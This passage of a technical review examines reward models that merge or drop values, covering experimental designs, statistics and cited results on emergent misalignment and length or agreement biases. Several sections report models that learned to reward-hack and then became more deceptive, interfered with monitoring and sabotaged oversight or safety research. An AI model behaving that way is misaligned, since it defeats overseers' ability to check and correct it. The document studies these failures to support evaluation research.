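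The argument relies on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm watches an expert, such as a driver, and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as keeping a safe distance or staying in lane. It then finds a policy whose average feature values match the expert's. To perform within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to watch m demonstrations, where

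m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count, roughly ten steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. With the essay's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of samples required by a factor of 177, which the essay rounds to about 200. The essay concludes that if learning complex values took 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

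The essay's absolute numbers are too pessimistic because it treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent. ε applies to the total discounted reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum, 1,000 features need about 2.1 million demonstrations for either value of γ.

The factor of 177 is also doubtful, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations and fewer may be enough. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a bound for a different algorithm in which the number of features, k, appears only inside a logarithm. They believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With that bound, 1,000 features need only about 1.8 times as many demonstrations as 10. The improvement is possible because the absolute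 values of the reward's weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature's total, however many features there are.

A more basic reply is that both theorems assume the learner already has the features. The bound covers only what it takes to learn from an expert after someone has defined concepts such as "safe distance" or "honesty". A commenter on the essay makes the same point about the single directions for good and bad behaviour that researchers have found in language models, arguing that they are compact only because the network has already learned the concept of goodness.

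A pretrained backbone supplies many features, and fitting a few weights to them takes less data than fitting thousands, as low-rank personalisation shows. But this saving helps only if the few features cover what people value. Abbeel and Ng state that if the features leave out part of the true reward, the learner's performance can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest error this omission causes in the reward, and no number of demonstrations removes this shortfall.

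In the two-attribute example, suppose the only feature is a and the expert acts at (0.71, 0.71). A learner that matches the expert on a can have any b from 0 to 0.71, so its true value could be as low as 0.71, half the expert's. A few demonstrations would be enough to learn a precisely, but adding more would provide no information about b. The sample-size argument is therefore a reason to hope that human values have few dimensions, but it doesn't justify giving a reward model fewer dimensions than those values have.

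## Whether collapsed values generalise wrongly in trained models

In theory, strong optimisation sacrifices attributes that the reward leaves out. To show that this happens in practice because a reward model merged or dropped a value, researchers need evidence that the reward model gives wrong scores in new situations and that a policy trained on those scores then behaves badly. Most of the evidence covers only one of the two, usually the policy.

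### An experiment that would show causation

To test whether collapsed values generalise wrongly, researchers would need to vary only how many attributes a reward model separates. For example, they could train two reward models on the same comparisons, one in the usual way and one with a narrow layer before the reward head that forces factual accuracy and agreement with the user onto one direction. If the two models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, the researchers would train a policy on each and test both policies on questions where the user is wrong.

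Two more reward models would help rule out other explanations. One would have a random restriction of the same size, to test whether any restriction makes the scores worse. The other would separate accuracy from agreement but trade them off at the same average rate as the merged model. If a policy trained on this second model did as badly as the merged model's policy, the trade-off rate would be enough to explain the failure.

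Testing the reward models alone would not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that remove a reward model's bias toward one feature. It proves that an evaluator can't always tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a correction helps or makes the policy worse, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. In the proof, the cases where the correction helps and where it harms differ only in the starting policy, so the experiment should use more than one starting model.

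No known experiment combines all these steps. Joint training on choices and ratings changed both the training signal and the embedding, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train a policy in their test with correlated qualities.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examined policies trained on faulty learned rewards, though not in language models. It found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and hidden information can all make a learned reward worse. Policies trained on such rewards scored high on the learned reward and low on the true one. Hiding information resembles dropping an attribute, but it doesn't hold the data or the accuracy fixed.

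Another design changes how strongly one attribute correlates with the labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds the phrase "Yes, you are right." to part of a preference dataset, for example 40 per cent, and puts it in the chosen response 70 per cent of the time. If exactly one response in each altered pair has the phrase, a Bradley-Terry model that learned the pattern would add log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to that response's reward. This gives agreement a weight it shouldn't have, but doesn't stop the reward model from representing agreement and accuracy separately.

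A policy can also confuse two attributes even when its reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer in the biased training set was always option A, and the policy learned to choose by position. A causal experiment would therefore have to use the same policy training prompts with every reward model.

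A reward with many separate criteria does not guarantee good results in new situations either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained with rubric rewards on medical questions and tested on a different medical benchmark. Its true score on that benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell to about 28 per cent, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

### Harmful preferences spread in reward models

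*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reward models. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer labelled as better. As a control, they trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled as better. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model. The table shows the results for the reward model built on Llama.

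| | Original | Politeness control | Medical harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Prefers harmful answers to open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average lead of the sound advice, in points | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| RewardBench 2 score | 83.8 | not reported | 78.5 | 79.0 |

In the seven domains outside its training, the model preferred harmful advice in 86.0 per cent of pairs after medical training and in 97.3 per cent after financial training. A developer who looked only at the overall benchmark score would see a drop of about five points. On open-ended questions, however, the models still mostly preferred the sound answer, and on the safety part of RewardBench 2 their scores fell by 7 to 11 points but their preferences did not reverse.

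The reversal came from a small rotation, not from dimensional collapse. In the original model, the average embedding of sound responses was 14.9 degrees closer to the reward head than the average embedding of harmful ones. It was still 1.2 degrees closer after politeness training, but 1.1 to 1.4 degrees further away after harmful training. The angle between the sound and harmful embeddings did shrink after harmful training, from 27.6 degrees to 3.5, but it also shrank to 4.0 degrees in the politeness control, which still preferred the sound advice in more than 90 per cent of pairs.

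Compression may still make a reward model more fragile. In the control, the average lead fell by a factor of 12 but its standard deviation only by a factor of six, from 13.3 to 2.3. If the leads are normally distributed, the model should make errors on about 9 per cent of pairs, close to the 9.5 per cent observed. The control data may also have contributed to the errors, since the politer answers tended to be vaguer and more reassuring, and the harmful answers were reassuring too.

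Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on these reward models, but they did train ordinary language models on the same pairs. The results show why a preference for harm in a reward model isn't proof of harmful behaviour in a policy. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful response a higher likelihood per token in 67 to 71 per cent of pairs, up from 25 per cent. Yet none of the 800 answers that the DPO models wrote to open-ended questions were misaligned. The angle between the embeddings of sound and harmful responses also grew from 19 degrees to more than 50, so preferences can reverse without compression.

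### Emergent misalignment in policies

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with an AI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A single reward number per response was therefore enough to cause the spread. The grader followed written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what training with a learned reward model that merges values would do.

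To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the direction of the strongest one, which they named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

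Another group, led by Anna Soligo, argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same misalignment direction. They computed each direction as a difference between average activations, and the cosines between datasets were mostly above 0.8. To test such a direction, researchers can remove it from the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad medical advice:

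| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the same base model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the model's own direction eliminated about 70 per cent of the misalignment, but removing the direction from insecure code more than tripled it. In OLMo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. The 2025 agreement between datasets may therefore reflect their shared advice format. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5 per cent.

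They also found that misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the distance between a prompt's activations and the centre of the training prompts, measured before fine-tuning, had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were. If a single switch from good to bad explained the effect, distance should matter much less.

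The behaviour also has more than one dimension. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of misbehaviour. The participation ratio of these changes was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data. The first component explained 77.5 per cent of the variance, the second mainly tracked deception, and the third mainly tracked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

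The ratio of 1.63 describes variation between models, because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average first. It doesn't show that each model has one or two directions for bad behaviour. The average shift ranged from 0.001 in the least susceptible model to 0.565 in the most susceptible, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Such differences would create a large first component even if every kind of misbehaviour had its own direction inside every model. Factor analyses of human questionnaires have the same limitation.

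Estimates of how often the effect occurs vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Low rates are especially hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and the usual test still classed 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned.

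### Misalignment after reward hacking

Emergent misalignment usually starts with harmful examples, but in Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, it started with a policy that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that learning to cheat greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

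The study's most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds no dimensions to the reward. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model is still rewarded for cheating, but the misconduct spreads less to other behaviour. How far misconduct spreads therefore depends partly on the instructions that accompany the reward, which a count of the reward's dimensions would miss. So the spread may not mean that the policy represents cheating and other misconduct along one direction.

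Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. Training the model to cheat thus led to some kinds of misconduct and not others, which is hard to explain with a single direction.

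### Good behaviour can spread too

If several values share a direction, training that improves one should also improve the others, just as bad data about one would harm the others. For example, a policy trained with a reward model that merged honesty with care could learn both from examples of either.

Some evidence for this comes from policies. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent. The same number of examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. However, at the end of the longer training runs, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one retrained on secure code.

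Response length may explain some of these quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. With responses of equal length, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Good behaviour also seems to spread less than bad behaviour in models that start out well behaved. Domingues and colleagues also trained their models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts as the harmful ones. Misbehaviour fell by an average of 0.023 on their scale after this training, compared with a rise of 0.233 after harmful training. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because models that rarely express hostility to humans have little room to improve on that measure. Deception started at an average rate of 54 per cent, which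 left more room for improvement, and it fell by 0.114 on the scale, or roughly five percentage points.

### Four components in *Alignment Is Localized*

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, comes closest to counting the dimensions that preference training changes in a policy. The experiment compares Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, with its instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations at one layer into the base model and measured the change in

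log p(chosen response) − log p(rejected response)

on 80 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The strongest effects were in the middle layers. Chaudhury then reduced the tuned activations at layer 9 to their top four principal components before copying them. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

Chaudhury's controls were random noise and the base model's own activations, and both had almost no effect. These results show that the tuned activations matter, but not that these four components in particular do. Chaudhury did not test a random four-dimensional subspace, which is an important omission because random directions in SparseRM predicted preferences almost as well as selected ones. The base model's own top four components would be another useful control, since reducing activations to four components could change the result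 by itself.

It is also unclear how much of the variance the four components explain, because the text gives about 15 per cent and a table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the higher figure is right, the four components reproduce nearly the whole activation, so we should expect them to reproduce its effect. Even a better-controlled result would show only that four components are enough to change the gap between two log-probabilities in one small policy. The policy could still represent many values separately, within those components or outside them.

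### Rewards that favour length or agreement

Reward models often favour long answers and answers that agree with the user. These biases affect policies, so they are a good test of whether the fault is too few dimensions or wrong weights. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. They used four random seeds for each setting.

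| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, both stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused these changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the policy's tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change.

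This experiment is the closest thing to a causal test in a policy, and it varies the weight on length. The reward model and its embeddings were the same in every run, so the number of attributes the model could separate did not change. Changing the weight was enough to make the policy worse on a different attribute.

A single weight for length may also be right on average but wrong for some prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that subtracts the average trend between length and reward. Across all responses to one benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 in five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original bias. Fixing this requires a weight that varies with the prompt.

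Agreement and length are also correlated in the answers policies write. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery even if the reward model represents agreement and length separately.

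Some biases come from an attribute that should have no weight. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. As Rogero recounts, policies trained with this reward model learned to mention such creatures, and their answers then went into the training data of later models. The reward model had learned an extra consideration, which is the opposite of collapse.

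The loss of accuracy under the length penalty could still involve a merger in the reward model's embedding. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. The embedding may merge confident correct answers with confident wrong ones, or the reward head may give the difference between them too little weight. The experiment did not test which explanation is right.

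## Tests for missing or merged dimensions

If the honest responses in a test set are also the polite ones, a reward model that ignores honesty can get every pair right. To detect this, researchers need responses that are honest but impolite, or polite but dishonest. A full test has five steps, each of which can miss something. Researchers write suitable pairs, record how the score responds, estimate how many independent patterns the results contain, plant a known preference to check the method, and train a policy.

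### Writing the pairs

The simplest pairs differ in one attribute. A language model can create such a pair by rewriting a response, for example to make it less honest, but it often changes other things even when told not to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6, and its rewritten version, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the typos, rather than the opening vowel, had lowered the original score.

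Comparing the two rewrites with each other correctly gives an effect of zero. The correction also changes the results for real attributes. Across several leading reward models, simply comparing responses with and without an attribute gave much larger estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did.

The correction works only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. Suppose it makes responses blunter when it adds honesty and more polite when it removes honesty. A reward model that scores only politeness will then seem to penalise honesty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats such rewrites as approximations because perfect ones can't be produced. Rating politeness separately would reveal the problem, and using two different rewriters would help, since concept directions in Skywork depended on which model wrote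 the examples.

The test also needs conflict pairs, in which each response is better on one attribute and worse on the other. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a natural example. When the question was what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract, the answer tuned for helpfulness speculated about the player's future, while the one tuned for honesty kept to the source passage. Many prompts produce no conflict. For example, on a question about scanning files for credit card numbers, the answer tuned for honesty also avoided a coding mistake and a privacy risk.

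### Benchmarks of value conflict

Several recent benchmarks set values against each other, but most test what language models write, not how reward models score responses. Researchers could adapt these benchmarks to reward models by writing one response for each side of a conflict.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 conflicts between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of ten, such as power against universalism or benevolence. This leaves out 33 of the 45 possible pairs, including neighbours such as conformity and tradition. Because people tend to rate neighbouring values alike, a reward model may be most likely to merge them.

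*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has a similar gap. It keeps a user's request fixed and changes which of two values the system prompt puts first. Its largest set has 16 pairs of values, including honesty against wellbeing and fairness against privacy. The paper notes that honesty and transparency overlap, but no pair sets one against the other.

Medical cases are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) has 50 cases built on four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Autonomy conflicts with non-maleficence in 28 cases, and justice with non-maleficence in 12. The average case involves more than two conflicts, so you can't tell from the score on one case which conflict determined it.

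*ToolAlignBench* (2026) covers AI agents in regulated industries whose safety training conflicts with instructions from the company that deploys them, such as an instruction to keep a matter confidential. According to the paper, such conflicts have no single correct resolution. They are still usable here because the test measures whether the score responds to each value, which doesn't require knowing which value should win.

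Two benchmarks try to separate a value from other reasons for preferring a response. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) combines values, such as justice and harm avoidance, with shallow preferences to see which a model generalises. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models directly, using pairs of responses that are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they suit a particular user. Leading reward models did poorly on it.

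### A worked example

The next step is to record the change in score for each attribute in several contexts. The invented scores below are for three reward models in three contexts, listed in the order medical question, essay feedback, condolence letter.

| Invented score differences | Model that separates honesty and politeness | Model that merges them | Model that ignores honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
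| Ordinary pair: honest and polite minus dishonest and rude | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Conflict pair: honest and rude minus dishonest and polite | 4, 0, −4 | 0, 0, 0 | −6, −6, −6 |
| Effect of honesty alone | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Effect of politeness alone | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Participation ratio of the two effects | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The conflict pairs can distinguish the three models, which no number of ordinary pairs can do. If the two effects add up, half the sum of the first two rows gives the effect of honesty, and half the difference gives the effect of politeness. Researchers can compare these figures with the results from single-attribute pairs. A mismatch would mean that the effects interact or that the rewrites changed something else.

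The matrix of attributes by contexts has one row for honesty alone and one for politeness alone. In the first model, honesty matters most for the medical question and politeness for the condolence letter, so neither row is a multiple of the other. The other two models both have a participation ratio of 1, one because the two attributes have identical effects and the other because honesty has no effect. Researchers should therefore check the size of each row before computing a rank.

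A model can have a ratio of 1 even if its embedding doesn't merge the attributes. It could represent them along separate directions and give them the same relative weight in every context. To check, researchers can keep the backbone fixed and train a new reward head on some of the conflict pairs. If the new head picks the honest response in other conflict pairs, the embedding separates the attributes. Researchers also can't use the matrix to learn about contexts or attributes they left out.

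Very few real conflict pairs exist. Nadaf compared responses that honestly corrected a false claim with responses that flattered the user by agreeing with it. Skywork and ArmoRM both strongly favoured the correction, though in only two pairs each. Yet Skywork's direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.34 with its reward head, so a researcher who looked only at directions might have expected the model to favour flattery.

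### The shuffled baseline

Noise raises the rank of a matrix estimated from data. Suppose each entry in the example averages 25 pairs whose score differences have a standard deviation of 5, so the standard error is 1. The model that merges honesty and politeness would then typically have a participation ratio of about 1.1, and the ratio would exceed 1.2 about one time in 20. Its entropy rank, computed on the singular values, would be about 1.5, which could be mistaken for partial separation of the two values.

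Researchers can find the noise level in real data by shuffling the labels "honesty" and "politeness" among the single-attribute pairs within each context and recomputing the rank many times. If the reward model treats the two attributes alike, swapping the labels makes no systematic difference to the rank. If the rank with the original labels is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled ranks, that is evidence that the model separates the attributes.

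A shuffle that breaks the link between rows shows what rank to expect if the attributes were nearly unrelated. Domingues and colleagues' shuffled baseline, for example, does this for kinds of misbehaviour. A real rank can be well below such a baseline but above the one from shuffled labels, in which case the attributes overlap without being identical.

### Planting a known preference

A low rank may mean only that the test is weak, so researchers should plant a preference and check whether the test detects it, as Eldagla and colleagues did for differences between people. In the example, they could take the model that merges the attributes and add six points to its score for every honest response to a medical question. The effect of honesty would then change from 3, 3, 3 to 9, 3, 3.

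The participation ratio rises only to 1.09, which noise alone would often produce. Comparing the rows directly detects the planted preference much more clearly. In the medical context, honesty now has an effect six points larger than politeness, with a standard error of about 1.4. The rank is therefore a poor detector of a value that matters in only one context, and researchers should also compare the rows entry by entry.

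Adding points to the scores tests the statistics but not the rewriting. Testing both would require training a reward model on comparisons that contain the planted preference, at several strengths. Even then, success would show only that the method finds preferences like the planted one. It might still miss a subtler kind of dishonesty, such as a true but misleading answer, because the rewrites might never include it.

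### Training a policy

The last step is to train a policy on the reward and check the attributes that should suffer, given the results of the earlier steps. In the example, a policy trained on the model that ignores honesty should become more polite, and less honest wherever honesty and politeness conflict. Researchers should write down the prediction before training and measure honesty without using that reward model.

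The largest relevant experiment measured overall preference rather than specific attributes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to label responses to the same 8,000 prompts and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and a few models without this training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

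Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on real human preferences predicted policy quality better, especially when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories where a reward model did worst. The correlation with the policies' ratings then reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. However, with only nine reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and this was one of many measures they tried.

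This step can also miss a fault. Frick and colleagues used DPO on responses already generated by the starting model, which puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new responses. A policy that stays honest under mild training might become dishonest under stronger training. Cost also limited the experiment to nine reward models and one starting model.

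### The distortion index

Wang and Huang propose a way to predict which attributes will suffer before anyone trains a policy. Their distortion index compares the weight a policy effectively gives an attribute with the attribute's true importance w:

D = λ(r / w) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers the attribute

D = 1 − λ if it does not

Here r is the attribute's weight in the reward, and λ is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. With λ = 0.5, an attribute with twice its proper weight w gets D = 1.5, and one the reward doesn't cover gets D = 0.5. A low D predicts that the policy will neglect the attribute. Wang and Huang suggest estimating w from experts or user studies, r from the reward model's gradients or from small changes to its inputs, and λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation.

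The claim that an attribute with a higher D gets more effort doesn't necessarily hold if the attributes differ in importance. Suppose honesty has a true importance of 3 and a reward weight of 0, politeness has 1 for each, and λ = 0.5. The effective weights are then 1.5 for honesty and 1 for politeness, so honesty gets more effort even though its D is 0.5 and politeness has a D of 1. The lower D does correctly mark honesty as the attribute that gets too little effort. If quality is the square root of effort, honesty gets 69 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 90.

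The index is less useful for finding the faults in the worked example. It gives all uncovered attributes the same value, so it can't rank them. It can also miss a merger, because a reward that rises with a shared direction for honesty and politeness will seem to cover both.

Nadaf implemented the idea in reward-lens with a different formula, in which a high value means neglect. The user supplies test pairs, each labelled with the attributes it targets. The software rescales the reward model's leads on these pairs so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. If c is a pair's rescaled lead, then

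coverage = 1 − (product of 1 − c over the attribute's pairs)

distortion = 1 − coverage / (highest coverage of any attribute)

Two pairs with c = 0.5 give a coverage of 0.75. Ten weak pairs with c = 0.2 give 0.89, so an attribute can look better covered just because it has more test pairs. If the user includes no honesty pairs, that gap in the test set gives honesty a distortion of 1, however the reward model scores honest responses.

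Nadaf did not test the predictions by training a policy, and Wang and Huang also leave experiments to future work. Nadaf proposes leaving one quality out of the evaluation, computing the index, training a policy by reinforcement learning, and checking whether the predicted quality is the one that deteriorates.

### Scoring every token

All these methods start from a list of attributes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did without one in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. That meant about 128,000 answers for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma.

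Even two models from the same developer differed. The lowest-scoring tokens of the Gemma model were mostly slurs and words for violence, while those of the Llama model were mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma model and training for helpfulness had a stronger effect on the Llama model.

They also had the models rank several thousand people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The average rank correlation between two reward models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, meaning they put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order.

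Many tokens scored badly whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst thing, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Changing the question therefore did not simply reverse the scores, and at least two things affect them: how good or bad the named thing is, and whether the word works as an answer. The models also tended to distinguish more finely among positive words than negative ones when asked about the best thing. When asked about the worst thing, they distinguished more finely among negative words on average, though only five of the ten models showed this reversal clearly.

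The method can reveal a merger that nobody thought to test for. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the models ranked it about 6,590th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such groups often appear in the unsafe, rejected responses in training data. If so, the reward models may have partly merged mentioning a group with insulting it. The human ranking is an imperfect standard, because the website's visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names.

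Scores for one-word answers are weak evidence that a value is missing. A reward model can score the word "honesty" highly and still score a flattering lie above an honest answer, and a single word can't contain a conflict between two values. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with very high or low scores. Many of the best-scoring ones were ungrammatical and full of emojis, so a high score evidently didn't require good grammar. Searching for high-scoring responses and checking what they lack could reveal other missing attributes.

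### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement between reward models may also be a warning sign. In the worked example, the model that merges the attributes and the one that ignores honesty differ by six points on every conflict pair, so a researcher could find those pairs by comparing the two models' scores. But comparing scores wouldn't reveal the problem if all the models ignored honesty, because they would agree with one another.

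Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c that they all share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, so it has no effect on disagreement. Adding more models reduces the effect of u on the average but not that of c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can never reveal c. If five models all give flattering lies four points too many, their scores are the same as if flattering lies really were four points better.

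An ensemble of models is less useful when their errors correlate. If the average correlation is ρ, J models are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to only about 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figure for the four models may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and the judge's own errors look like errors that the four models share.

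Reward models share errors because they share training data and backbones. Llama and Gemma reward models rank freedom and love differently, which Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining. An ensemble built only on Llama would not reveal this difference. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward training, but that shared failures survive even then. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one the biased average favours.

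Some methods nevertheless rely on disagreement to limit reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards when its models or its human annotators disagree. The method assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, which would be false if all the models and annotators had the same gap.

Ensembles are still useful against errors that differ between models. On 120 school mathematics problems, the average of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models. Finding a gap that all the models share takes evidence from outside the ensemble. In mathematics, researchers can get that evidence by checking the answers. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of −0.21 between the judges' scores. Another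 AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for people's verdicts on conflict pairs.
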